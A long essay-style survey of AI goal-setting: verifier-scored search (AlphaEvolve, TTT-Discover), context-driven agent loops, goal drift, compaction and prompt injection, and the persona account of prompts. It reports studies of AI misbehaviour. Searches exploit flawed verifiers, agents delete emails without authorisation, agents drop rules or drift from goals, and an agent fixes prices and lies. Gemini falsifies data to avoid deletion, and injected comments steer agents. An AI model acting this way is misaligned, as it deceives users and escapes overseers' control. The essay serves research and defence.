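Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time on the matrix problem, averaging results over three runs. In the version without evolution, every prompt contained the same initial program. Other versions left out the background material in the prompt, used only a small model, or allowed changes only to the loss function. Each version did clearly worse than the full system. Removing evolution or background material also worsened results on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal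 spheres can touch a central one.

How much a better model helps depends on the problem. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that FunSearch's results didn't depend much on the choice of model, and they describe the model as a source of varied programs that occasionally contain good ideas. On the first autocorrelation problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive model with one that cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. The cheap model needed only about twice as many calls, so it could beat the previous human record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only the expensive model sometimes did worse than runs that used both, possibly because the cheap model added variety.

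Evolution isn't always necessary. Yuksekgonul and colleagues sampled 25,600 independent answers to the minimum overlap problem from gpt-oss-120b, an open model. The best reached 0.380906, which beats AlphaEvolve's 0.380924, although AlphaEvolve had used older models. OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, reached only 0.380965 with the same model and number of samples, but its long prompts caused many answers to be cut off. Independent answers can do well here partly because each one contains a program that can run its own numerical search for up to ten minutes.

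### Candidates that exploit the verifier

The first problem that Georgiev and colleagues attempted asks how large a function's overlap with shifted copies of itself can stay over a range of shifts, relative to the square of the area under the function. Mathematicians had already proved that this ratio can't exceed 0.411. The model could propose any function, and the verifier estimated the integrals numerically. The search always ended up with a highly irregular function that got an impossibly high score because the numerical method misestimated its integrals.

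For a simple version of the trick, suppose a program estimates the area under a curve from its height at 1,000 evenly spaced points. If the curve has a narrow dip at each of these points, the estimate will be close to zero. The score divides by the square of this estimate, so it can come out far too high.

This can happen without the model intending it. If one candidate in 10,000 exploits the flaw by accident and outscores every legitimate one, the loop will keep it, put it into later prompts and build on it. The more candidates a search tries, the more likely it is to find such a flaw. Georgiev and colleagues saw similar behaviour elsewhere, for example when a verifier checked that a function was positive only at selected points, or relied on answers from a cheap language model.

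Better verifiers can prevent much of this. For the overlap problem, the researchers would now allow only step functions with fixed step widths, whose integrals a program can compute exactly. For the uncertainty principle, they had both a fast verifier using ordinary decimal arithmetic and a slow one using exact fractions. A fast verifier that accepts some wrong answers can guide a search as long as a reliable one checks the winner, although the search may waste most of its effort on them.

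Some high scores are less clearly cheating. TTT-Discover wrote a GPU program that beat the best human entry in a speed competition. The program stores some numbers at reduced precision, which the competition's rules allowed. The organisers praised it but warned that the reduced precision could cause numerical problems in full workloads. The verifier measured speed and accuracy on the competition's tests, but a user might also need the program to be stable outside those tests.

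### Training the model during the search

TTT-Discover updates the model's weights with reinforcement learning while it works on a single problem. It runs 50 rounds of 512 attempts, starting from promising earlier solutions, and trains the model on the scores after each round. A run costs about $500.

Its training objective differs from the usual one, because only the best solution matters. Instead of the average reward, it increases

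J = log E[ exp(βR) ]

where R is the reward, E is the average over attempts, and β sets how much extra weight the best attempts get. Take the earlier gamble, in which action A always pays 5 and action B pays 10 a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing. With β = 0.1, A has the higher value, 0.50 against 0.16. With β = 1, B is ahead, 7.7 to 5. Choosing B was a mistake for a policy that had to live with its average result, but it makes sense here. Fifty tries at B will almost certainly include a 10, and the program can throw the rest away.

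Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the parts of the method on the chip-programming problem. The best human program took 1,371 microseconds.

| Trains the model | Reuses earlier solutions | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5,352 |
| Yes | No | 5,274 |
| No | Yes | 2,061 |
| Yes | Yes | 1,203 |

Reuse made the larger difference, and training helped substantially only when combined with reuse. A good program for this task seems to require many improvements in a row, which a single attempt can't make.

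If the model is fixed, replacing the verifier and clearing the database removes the old target completely. Training the model also makes its weights favour the kinds of program that scored well, so it would carry some of the old target into a new search. As in the chess network described earlier, the target may not be stored in any single place in the weights. For example, the model may have learned to propose programs that move less data, without representing running time anywhere.

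The training in TTT-Discover is easy to undo, because it adds a small set of weights to the model and trains only those. Removing them restores the original model. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) confines the training further, to a small guidance model that learns during the search to propose high-level changes. A larger model writes the solutions without being trained on the problem, so only the guidance model needs resetting if the target changes.

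### Goals that no program can score

Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments, because AlphaEvolve needs an automatic score for every candidate. Even an automatic check may not be enough. A proof checker can determine whether a finished proof is valid, but if every failed attempt scores zero, the scores don't show which came closest. Romera-Paredes and colleagues left theorem proving out of FunSearch's scope for this reason, and TTT-Discover is likewise limited to problems with graded scores. This limit applies to the method, not to AI mathematics in general. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists many open problems that OpenAI's models have since solved, including ones posed by Erdős.

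Sometimes a person can improve the search by scoring the same goal differently. Georgiev and colleagues wanted to arrange cylinders so that every pair touched. Counting touching pairs would give no credit for near misses, so they scored the distances between the cylinders instead, which made the search faster and more successful.

Other goals can be measured only through a proxy. TTT-Discover improved a method for removing noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells, raising its benchmark score from 0.64 to between 0.71 and 0.73. A biologist who reviewed the work cautioned that a better score may not bring new biological insight, which is hard to measure. Until someone works out how to compute insight, no verifier can be swapped in to direct the search toward it.

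AlphaEvolve can also use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to measure with a program, such as the simplicity of the code. This allows more kinds of goals, but the grades may be as unreliable as those in tree search. The standard is stricter in mathematics, where Google Research's *AI as a research partner* says a discovery needs either a proof that a computer can check or certification by a human expert. An expert can judge whether a theorem is interesting as well as true, but cannot do so for thousands of candidates in a row.

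## Agent loops with the goal written in the context

Most jobs that people give AI agents have no scoring function like AlphaEvolve's. Someone asks for a bug fix or a tidier inbox in a sentence or two, and a scaffold calls a model repeatedly until the model's output marks the task as finished. The goal is part of the context, which is all the text the model receives in one call.

### One cycle of the loop

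The pattern goes back to ReAct, a 2022 method in which a model repeatedly writes a thought, takes an action such as a web search, and reads the result. In 2023, AutoGPT and similar open-source programs ran similar loops with little supervision. The user typed a few goals, the program put them into every prompt, and the model chose its own next tasks. Current agents still reason, act and read the result, as *Slipstream* (2026) describes.

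*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file.

1. The program assembles a prompt. It contains a system message, descriptions of the available tools, general instructions for the model, rules about file access, the user's standing instructions and the current folder. The request comes last.
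2. The model writes some reasoning and requests a tool call, in this case a command that prints the README.
3. The program runs the command and adds the reasoning, the call and the output to the end of the prompt.
4. The program sends the longer prompt back to the model, which might edit the file next. The model can also call a planning tool to update a written list of tasks.
5. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message without a tool call. The user can then reply, for example that the diagram is missing the bike shed.

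In these agent loops, the model generates each step, evaluates the result and determines when to stop. The surrounding code keeps no list of candidates and scores nothing, unlike the code in Tree of Thoughts or AlphaEvolve, so the prompt often contains the only statement of what counts as success. A coding agent can run a test suite, but the model usually determines whether to run it and how to respond to a failure.

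### Many copies of one goal

A long session contains the goal in several places. The table is based mainly on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic describes the agent in *How the agent loop works*.

| Place | Who writes it | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Developer | The program sends it with every call |
| Instruction file (CLAUDE.md) | User or organisation | The program adds it to every call |
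| Request | User | It stays in the history until a summary replaces it |
| Task list | Model | The model updates it during the work |
| Memory notes | Model | The program loads them in later sessions |
| Message to a subagent | Model | It starts a separate conversation |
| Summary of earlier work | Model | It replaces the older history |

A subagent is a second loop that handles part of the task. It loads its own system prompt and the instruction file, but it doesn't see the main conversation, and only its final answer goes back. If the user changes the request while a subagent is working, the subagent will presumably continue with the old version until someone passes on the change. The agent's past actions also indicate a goal, since fifty steps of cutting costs suggest that the next step should cut costs too. (The activations may hold yet another copy.)

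A scaffold may leave old text in the context when something changes. If a user changes the file permissions during a Codex session, Codex adds a new message and keeps the earlier one, because the server can reuse its computation only for the unchanged beginning of a prompt. The model then has to infer that the later message applies.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when only one copy of the goal changes in *Inherited Goal Drift*. An agent managed a simulated investment fund for 15 steps under a system prompt that told it to maximise profits. The researchers then changed the goal in the system prompt to minimising emissions and left the rest of the history as it was. Throughout, messages in the simulation argued against whichever goal was active.

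The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately. Qwen3-235B consistently kept to the old one, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 without its reasoning mode, although Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning was good at switching. Mixed behaviour was very rare. Replacing a sentence can be enough to retarget one model, while another continues with the goal implied by its history.

### When a summary rewrites the goal

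A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When the history nears that limit, the scaffold has a model summarise it and continues from the summary. This step, called compaction, can accidentally change the target.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, had an agent go through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but told it not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, when a message told it to continue without authorising any deletions, it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had dropped the instruction. Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13, so restoring it isn't always enough. In one session the paper describes, the summary had also changed the task to deleting promotional emails and spam.

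That agent used gpt-oss-120b, a fairly small model by current standards, but the problem also affects stronger ones. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a long task with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one of the rules and the tenth about two. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73, even though they were prompted to include constraints that should persist. Some agents cheated, but they began before the first summary, so the missing rules can't explain why they started.

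In 44 real coding sessions, summaries dropped 6.2% of the requirements for features, 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover what it is building from its own files, but a rule about how to build it may exist only in the conversation. If the summary drops that rule, the agent continues towards the main goal without the limit the user set.

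*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) isolated the effect of the missing text. With one model, a summary that omitted a rule led to violations in 60% of runs, and the same summary with the rule restored led to none. Compaction did not increase the violation rate when the rule was in the system message, which the program preserved, but raised it by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user instruction. One remedy is to store rules separately and add them back after every summary. In Chen's main tests, this eliminated violations and added about 47 tokens. Claude Code does something similar with CLAUDE.md, and Anthropic recommends putting lasting rules there instead of in the first request.

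### Drifting away from a goal that is still there

An agent may also stop pursuing a goal that remains in its context. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, call this goal drift, and they built the investment simulation to measure it. The system prompt gives the agent one goal, either profit or low emissions. News articles and emails from stakeholders then make the case for the other, but never instruct the agent to change its goal. The drift score is

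GD = φ_b − φ_e

where φ_e is the share of the available budget that the agent puts into stocks that suit its goal, and φ_b is the same share in a run without pressure. If pressure lowers the share from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. The score can't go below zero.

The wording of the goal greatly affected drift. When the prompt simply stated the profit goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both had drift scores above 0.9. Drift almost disappeared when the prompt added that profit was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore emissions completely. The high scores with the shorter prompt are therefore weak evidence of an unstable goal. A human fund manager whose stakeholders keep writing about pollution might also conclude that "maximise profits" was not meant to be the whole instruction.

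In another test, the agent first had to pursue profit as a temporary step and then return to reducing emissions. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch. Even when the temporary phase had lasted 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, its only lapse was that it sometimes left a few of the old stocks unsold. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Overall, every model drifted to some extent, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

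Arike and colleagues also tested what causes the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most models drifted much less, so distance from the system prompt doesn't seem to be the main cause. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that models imitate their own earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation weren't statistically significant.

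Newer models drift less under the original pressure. Menon and colleagues found practically no drift over 30 steps in models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then had these models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Several continued in the same direction, and only GPT-5.1 recovered reliably across the tests. When the goal had changed before the takeover, most models identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the stocks they had inherited.

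In a second simulation, where agents ordered the queue in an emergency room, most models recovered from an inherited history, possibly because the task was simpler. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. But the takeover result matters for any system in which one agent continues another's work, because the new agent inherits a record of behaviour along with the written goal.

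### Trying less hard than the model could

An agent can keep to the right goal and still put too little effort into it. Measuring this requires separating effort from ability, which drift scores and ordinary benchmarks don't do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the agent's average result on a task, R₀ is the average result of choosing at random, and R* is the best result that the agent's measured abilities would allow. A score of 1 means that the agent makes full use of its abilities, and a score of 0 means that it does no better than chance. (This GD is unrelated to the drift score.)

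In one task, the agent has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. The researchers separately tested how accurately each model estimates the height of a single block. They then simulated which towers a model with those errors would build if it always picked the two blocks it believed were tallest. Goal-directedness is the agent's improvement over random towers divided by the simulated improvement. If random towers average 15 cm, simulated towers 17 cm and the agent's towers 16.5 cm, the agent scores 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it builds as well as its measurement errors allow.

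Most of the models tested in spring 2025 scored below 1 on at least some tasks. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger job, though they measured more carefully when it was the whole job. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Motivational prompts helped only somewhat. The study left out reasoning models because they frequently made up the environment's responses.

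Part of the shortfall could still be a lack of ability. Combining several subtasks while keeping track of the overall goal may be a separate skill, which tests of the individual subtasks would miss. Either way, naming a goal in a prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will apply everything it can do to that goal. After retargeting, an agent can pursue the new goal and still produce a worse plan than the same model could have found.

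### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A model that fails might make the same mistake every time or a different one on each attempt. Only the first kind looks like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper partly by Anthropic researchers, separate the two by giving a model the same task many times and splitting its error into two parts:

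error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's typical answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Incoherence is variance divided by total error. If a model always picks the same wrong option on a multiple-choice question, its incoherence is 0. If its wrong answers are spread across the wrong options, its incoherence is high because most of its error is variance.

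The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Because harder questions also lead to longer reasoning, the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median were much more incoherent than shorter ones, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

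However, length itself may not cause the incoherence. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. One possible explanation is that a larger budget leaves room to correct errors, whereas a model that runs long on its own is often unsure how to proceed. Averaging several answers also helped, because an average of E answers has roughly 1/E the variance of a single answer. Agents often can't do this because actions such as sending an email can't be repeated and averaged.

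Larger models weren't reliably more coherent. In the Qwen3 family, incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

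Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence supports this for tasks like the ones they tested, which had clear right answers and a training objective that probably matched the intended one. They expect bias to dominate when the training objective is badly specified. Even when variance accounts for a high share of the error, the remaining bias can be harmful, because an agent that is wrong in the same way in even a few per cent of its runs can do a lot of damage.

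### Anyone who can write to the context

The problems so far can arise without an attacker, but if the goal is text in the context, anyone who can add text there may be able to change it. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a code comment. If the model treats those instructions as a request, it applies its abilities to the attacker's goal, and the attacker doesn't need access to the weights.

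An agent's goal is easy to change because it is just text in the prompt, but this also means a sentence planted in the context can change it. The goal has no separate slot, so the model has to learn from training which parts of the text to treat as instructions. A verifier like AlphaEvolve's would still score the results by the original target, but in an ordinary agent loop the model that reads the planted sentence also judges progress.

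In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested a milder form of this influence. They put a rule in a project's instruction file, which the scaffold copied into the system prompt, and added code comments that gave reasons against the rule. In one experiment, the rule was to reuse a cached login to save time, and the comments gave security reasons for checking the login again. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first but broke it in every run by the ninth of 12 tasks.

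Comments were most effective when they appealed to values that the model already favoured. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 often abandoned rules that conflicted with security or privacy, but hardly ever abandoned rules that protected either one. Grok Code Fast 1 did give up privacy for more useful data. An employer might welcome some of these violations, such as an agent ignoring an instruction to put passwords in the source code. But an attacker could exploit the same tendency by inventing a security concern to stop an agent from following a legitimate instruction.

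### Ranking the sources

Developers handle conflicting instructions by ranking their sources and training models to follow the higher-ranked one. OpenAI researchers proposed a version of this in 2024, called the instruction hierarchy. Codex ranks roles in the order system, developer, user, assistant, and labels each message in the initial prompt with its role. Under such a ranking, a model should treat a command in a web page as information about the page and not as a request, but it does so only as reliably as it has learned to apply the ranking.

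Menon and colleagues tested conflicting instructions by telling an agent to maximise profits in the system prompt and to minimise emissions in a user message immediately afterwards. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in every run. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning usually followed the user. Reasoning made Sonnet, but not Gemini, more likely to follow the system prompt. Gemini had readily switched goals when the researchers edited its system prompt, so it probably processed the system prompt here too but gave the user's message priority.

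Following the user in that test isn't necessarily a serious failure, since a later message can look like a legitimate update. The test is also weak evidence about prompt injection, where the conflicting text comes from a web page or a tool and should have no authority. Qwen3-235B was the best of the other models at following the system prompt, but it was still among the most likely to continue another agent's drift.

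Other safeguards don't depend on the model's judgement. Anthropic describes the instructions in CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration" and recommends a hook for actions that must never happen. A hook is ordinary code that runs at a set point in the loop, such as before a tool call, and can block the call. In the inbox experiment, a hook that required the user's approval for every deletion would have prevented all 30 violations, whatever the summary contained.

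Such code can block an action, but it can't make the model look for a better one. It also needs a condition that a program can check, which is easy to write for "ask before deleting" and much harder for "don't mislead the customer". And it may not cover every tool. For example, the sandbox that limits Codex's own command-line tool doesn't apply to tools from other providers, which have to enforce their own limits.

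## Does a prompt set an objective or select a character?

An agent that takes over a portfolio that has drifted from its goal under another agent can keep buying the wrong stocks, even though its system prompt still names the right goal. Text can therefore redirect a model without stating a new goal. Researchers explain the effect of prompts in two ways.

On the objective account, the prompt fills in the goal of a problem-solver. The model works like the map S(u, x) = p, and the words "find the cheapest plan" supply u. On the character account, the prompt is evidence about who is speaking, and the model continues as that speaker would, goals included. If c is the text so far, y is a continuation and z is a possible character, then

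P(y | c) = Σ_z P(z | c) · P(y | z, c)

Suppose a developer adds "You are a ruthless logistics manager" to the request for the cheapest delivery plan. If a prompt sets an objective, this shouldn't matter much, because the goal is still low cost. If a prompt selects a character, the added sentence makes ruthless characters more probable, and the new plan might have the driver driving longer than the law allows.

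### From simulators to the persona selection model

The character account goes back to "Simulators", a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus about GPT-3 and similar models, which had learned only to predict text. Janus compared such a model to the laws of physics, which determine how a person moves but don't share the person's aims. A good enough predictor can continue the words of a character with any goal, whether or not the character is good at reaching it. Training didn't teach these models to favour any one character, because it never scored the consequences of the models' output.

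Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, illustrate the idea with the game of 20 questions. A person tells a chatbot to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions and gives up. The chatbot then names an object that fits all its answers. If the person regenerates that last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits, so the object wasn't fixed at the start. Shanahan and colleagues think characters work the same way. Many characters fit the opening of a conversation, and each new line rules some out. In their view, the model that simulates the characters has no goals of its own. They were writing mainly about models with no training beyond text prediction. They also note that a chatbot with a hidden monologue could write its object down first, as a reasoning model now can.

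*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends the account to modern assistants, which have had a great deal of further training, known as post-training. It proposes that pre-training, the text-prediction phase, teaches a model a distribution over characters, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly interact with. Each post-training example raises the weight of versions of the Assistant that would have given that response and lowers the weight of the others. The result is still a distribution, which the prompt narrows further. On this view, one can predict what an AI assistant will do by asking what the Assistant would do.

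The post also qualifies its model. The Assistant may not explain all of a system's behaviour, and it may differ between contexts. Post-training can teach new skills, such as the syntax for calling tools. The network can also fall out of character or play the Assistant badly. These qualifications are reasonable, but they make the model hard to refute. For example, when Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "no" when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8 and then corrected itself, Marks and colleagues attributed this to a failed attempt to portray an Assistant with contradictory traits.

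### An alien with a mask or a neutral engine

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the network has goals apart from the character's. At one extreme, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant only because doing so serves them, so it might stop in an unfamiliar situation. This view is named after the shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction that internet memes show wearing a friendly mask. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system running a simulation, and only the Assistant has goals, even after post-training. A new prompt could then replace every goal in the system, whereas on the shoggoth view it would change only the character the network plays.

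Some positions fall between these two. Suppose post-training rewards a model for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to simulate a character who lies, or to switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case no character is lying, but the system still deceives its users. Marks and colleagues call the switching mechanism a router, and they think even a simple one could pursue a goal that none of its characters has.

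One of their experiments is evidence against the view that the model is a purely neutral engine. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message with two tasks, a probability puzzle if a coin came up heads and a request to help poison a city's water supply if it came up tails. When the model continued the user's sentence about the result, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, including ones with the sides swapped, it strongly favoured whichever result led to the task Claude prefers. The underlying pre-trained model usually gave each side about 50%. Predicting text alone gives no reason to bias a user's coin flip, so post-training must have changed more than what the model writes as the Assistant.

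That doesn't require a hidden agent, since the Assistant's preferences may carry over into other text. And post-trained models mostly write like pre-trained ones when the chat format is missing. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, treated a request for a poem about cats as part of a data file and completed the file. An alien with firm goals of its own would presumably show more of them without the chat format, though Marks and colleagues don't think these observations settle much.

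### Insecure code and the inferred villain

Stronger evidence for the character account comes from fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues trained chat models to answer coding requests with code that contained security holes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then behaved badly on general prompts too, with the largest effect in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Some models said they wanted to harm humans or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Training on secure code didn't cause it, and neither did training on insecure code framed as educational.

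This result is hard to explain on the objective account, because writing flawed code doesn't require a goal of harming people. On the character account, the training examples are evidence about what sort of speaker would write such code. Some invented numbers show how the inference works.

| Character | Probability before training | Chance of adding a security hole unasked | Probability after one example |
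|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 90% | 0.1% | 9% |
| Careless | 9% | 5% | 43% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 48% |

A commenter under the post objected that most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so the theory could have explained the absence of emergent misalignment just as easily. One of the authors replied that the examples were too blatant to look like carelessness, and that the relevant comparison is with the same model before fine-tuning. The table supports the second point. Even if careless characters were as likely as malicious ones to add such a blatant vulnerability, the malicious share would still rise from 1% to about 10%, because the example almost rules out the honest character. But the size of the effect depends on numbers that nobody has measured, and the commenter was right that predictions made in advance would be stronger evidence.

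The arithmetic also can't be taken literally. A second example would raise the probability of the malicious character to 92%. Fine-tuning uses far more than two examples, yet openly malicious answers remain fairly rare in these models. Marks and colleagues themselves consider strict probabilistic updating too strong a description of fine-tuning.

Some related results are harder to explain without a character. A model trained to use archaic bird names began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, such as by saying that the United States had 38 states. No shared goal connects bird names with the number of states, but a speaker from that century would use the old names and also say 38. Another model, trained to respond like the good Terminator of the second film, behaved like the evil one when the prompt gave the year as 1984, the year in which the first film is set.

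### Inoculation prompting

The broad misbehaviour largely disappears if researchers train on the same insecure code but change the prompts to ask for it, a technique called inoculation prompting. On the character account, this works because obeying a request reveals little about the speaker. If all three characters in the table would write insecure code 90% of the time when asked, seeing such code leaves their probabilities at 90%, 9% and 1%. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the post, reports that training in which Claude learned to cheat on coding tasks had a similar side effect and the same remedy.

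A plainer explanation is that training has little left to change if the prompt already produces the behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) tested this with harmless traits. In one test, the training signal favoured answers that were both playful and brief, and the training prompt included a request for brevity. Without that prompt, the trained model was almost as playful as one trained the ordinary way, but hardly briefer than before training. The more strongly a prompt brought out a trait before training, the less the trait tended to appear without the prompt afterwards. Brevity isn't evidence of a bad character, so we can explain this result without a theory of characters. A goal-conditioned policy that has learned which behaviour goes with which request would do the same.

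Inoculation also doesn't remove what the model has learned. Tan and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the system prompt "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back. "You write insecure code" also brought it back to some extent, which fits either account. But "You write secure code" did too, which is hard to explain on the character account, because someone who writes secure code should seem more trustworthy.

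Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, saw the same pattern with training data that could lead a model to identify itself as Hitler. Their inoculation prompt was an instruction to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might. After training, without a system prompt, none of the inoculated models identified as Hitler, and they gave misaligned answers 2% of the time, compared with 11% for models without inoculation. With the inoculation prompt added back, they identified as Hitler 90% of the time. In models trained with a different inoculation prompt, an instruction to adopt an "HHH" character (helpful, honest and harmless) significantly increased misaligned answers.

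The trigger seems to depend on wording as well as meaning. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the prompts contained an invented marker for a quarantined environment, and even negated versions of them often brought out the bad behaviour, though the strength varied widely between training runs. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts revive the behaviour more strongly when the activations they produce are closer to those produced by the inoculation prompt, and that this similarity predicts a prompt's strength better than similarity between the texts does. The fine-tuned model has apparently learned to behave this way in a range of contexts that doesn't match the set of prompts a reader would take to describe a villain.

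### Prompt snippets and scheming

Both accounts also have to explain how much a few sentences can change an agent's conduct. In one set of experiments, researchers studied scheming, here meaning covertly taking a harmful action, such as falsifying data to protect oneself. They used four realistic settings, each with an honest way to complete the task, and ran most conditions 100 times. Without added text, agents almost never schemed, except that Gemini 3 Pro did so in 3% of runs of a budgeting task where deleting the agent was the cheapest option.

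The researchers then added snippets that encouraged agency and goal-directedness. Adversarial snippets from earlier safety tests raised Gemini's rate in the budgeting task from 3% to 91%. Snippets from commercial products such as Cursor and Codex mostly left it near the baseline, but one from the Comet browser raised it to 59%, and Gemini cited that snippet's wording in its reasoning to justify the deception.

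Falsifying the budget doesn't serve the user's stated goal, so a problem-solver working harder on that goal wouldn't do it, but a character who values persistence above all might. The agent also responded to incentives as a self-interested character would. With the Comet snippet, the rate fell from 59% to 3% when the threat of deletion was removed.

Other changes fit neither account well. Removing the file-editing tool cut the rate of scheming to 7%, but removing all the tools raised it to 63%. A stable character with a stable aim should be less sensitive to which tools are available. When the user promised to read the spreadsheet later, scheming sometimes increased, apparently because the promise drew the model's attention to the chance to edit it first. The researchers attribute current scheming more to such associations than to coherent strategy.

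### Where the accounts make different predictions

| Change to the prompt | Objective account | Character account |
|---|---|---|
| New goal, same description of the speaker | Only choices that bear on the goal change | Style, honesty and effort may change too |
| A goal that no plausible character would hold | The model does as well as with an ordinary goal of equal difficulty | The model does worse |
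| New speaker, same goal | The result stays about the same | The model may pursue something else |

Everyday examples often fail to show whether a prompt sets an objective or selects a character. Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated business with instructions to maximise profits, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. A ruthless character would do that, but so would a problem-solver that measured success only by profit. A better test would look for lies that bring in no money, since the profit objective would not explain them.

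*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) has a suitable design. The prompt describes someone who likes or dislikes risk, and the model chooses which of two sales regions to take on and which of two phone cases to use. The regions have the same expected sales and the cases differ only in colour, so the description should affect the first choice but not the second. The design needs both questions because a model that ignored the description would also give steady answers about colour. Replacing the personality trait with a goal would test the first row of the table directly.

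For the second row, the planning results described earlier are some evidence for the objective account. Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well when the names were random strings, and few fictional characters would want one random string delivered to another. But a character who enjoys puzzles would accept that goal too. Stranger goals are hard to test because models have also had less practice with them. Unless the test matches the goals for difficulty, poor results might reflect weak heuristics rather than an implausible character.

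The evidence on the third row is mixed. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) analysed 145,090 posts and comments by agents with assigned personas. From a single text, a classifier picked the right persona out of 43 32.6% of the time, 14 times the chance rate. Assigned personas therefore change what models write, although the classifier could have relied on topics rather than goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) examined goals more directly. Telling models to act as human participants made their choice of goals only slightly more human, and the effects differed between models. Naming a character is evidently not enough to give a model that character's goals, at least when the description is as vague as "a human participant".

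### A character that takes on the goal

The closest thing to a direct test uses the network's internal activations. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had models choose between pairs of tasks and gave each task a score summarizing these choices. They then trained a probe, a weighted sum of the network's activations, to predict the scores, using only the default Assistant's choices.

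Under a prompt for an evil persona, Gemma-3-27B's scores had a slight negative correlation with the Assistant's (−0.15). If the probe had learned only the Assistant's preferences, its predictions should also have correlated negatively with the evil persona's scores, but the correlation was 0.24. The researchers also pushed the activations for one task along the probe's direction and those for the other task against it. Reversing the push changed the average chance of choosing the first task across six personas from about 5% to about 95%.

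So different characters seem to store their preferences partly in the same place, and the prompt changes what is stored there. Gilg and colleagues found nothing that all the personas were drawn to, which counts slightly against the shoggoth view. But a correlation of 0.24 is weak, the steering didn't work on the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, and on that model the probe didn't transfer between the Assistant and a sadistic persona created by fine-tuning.

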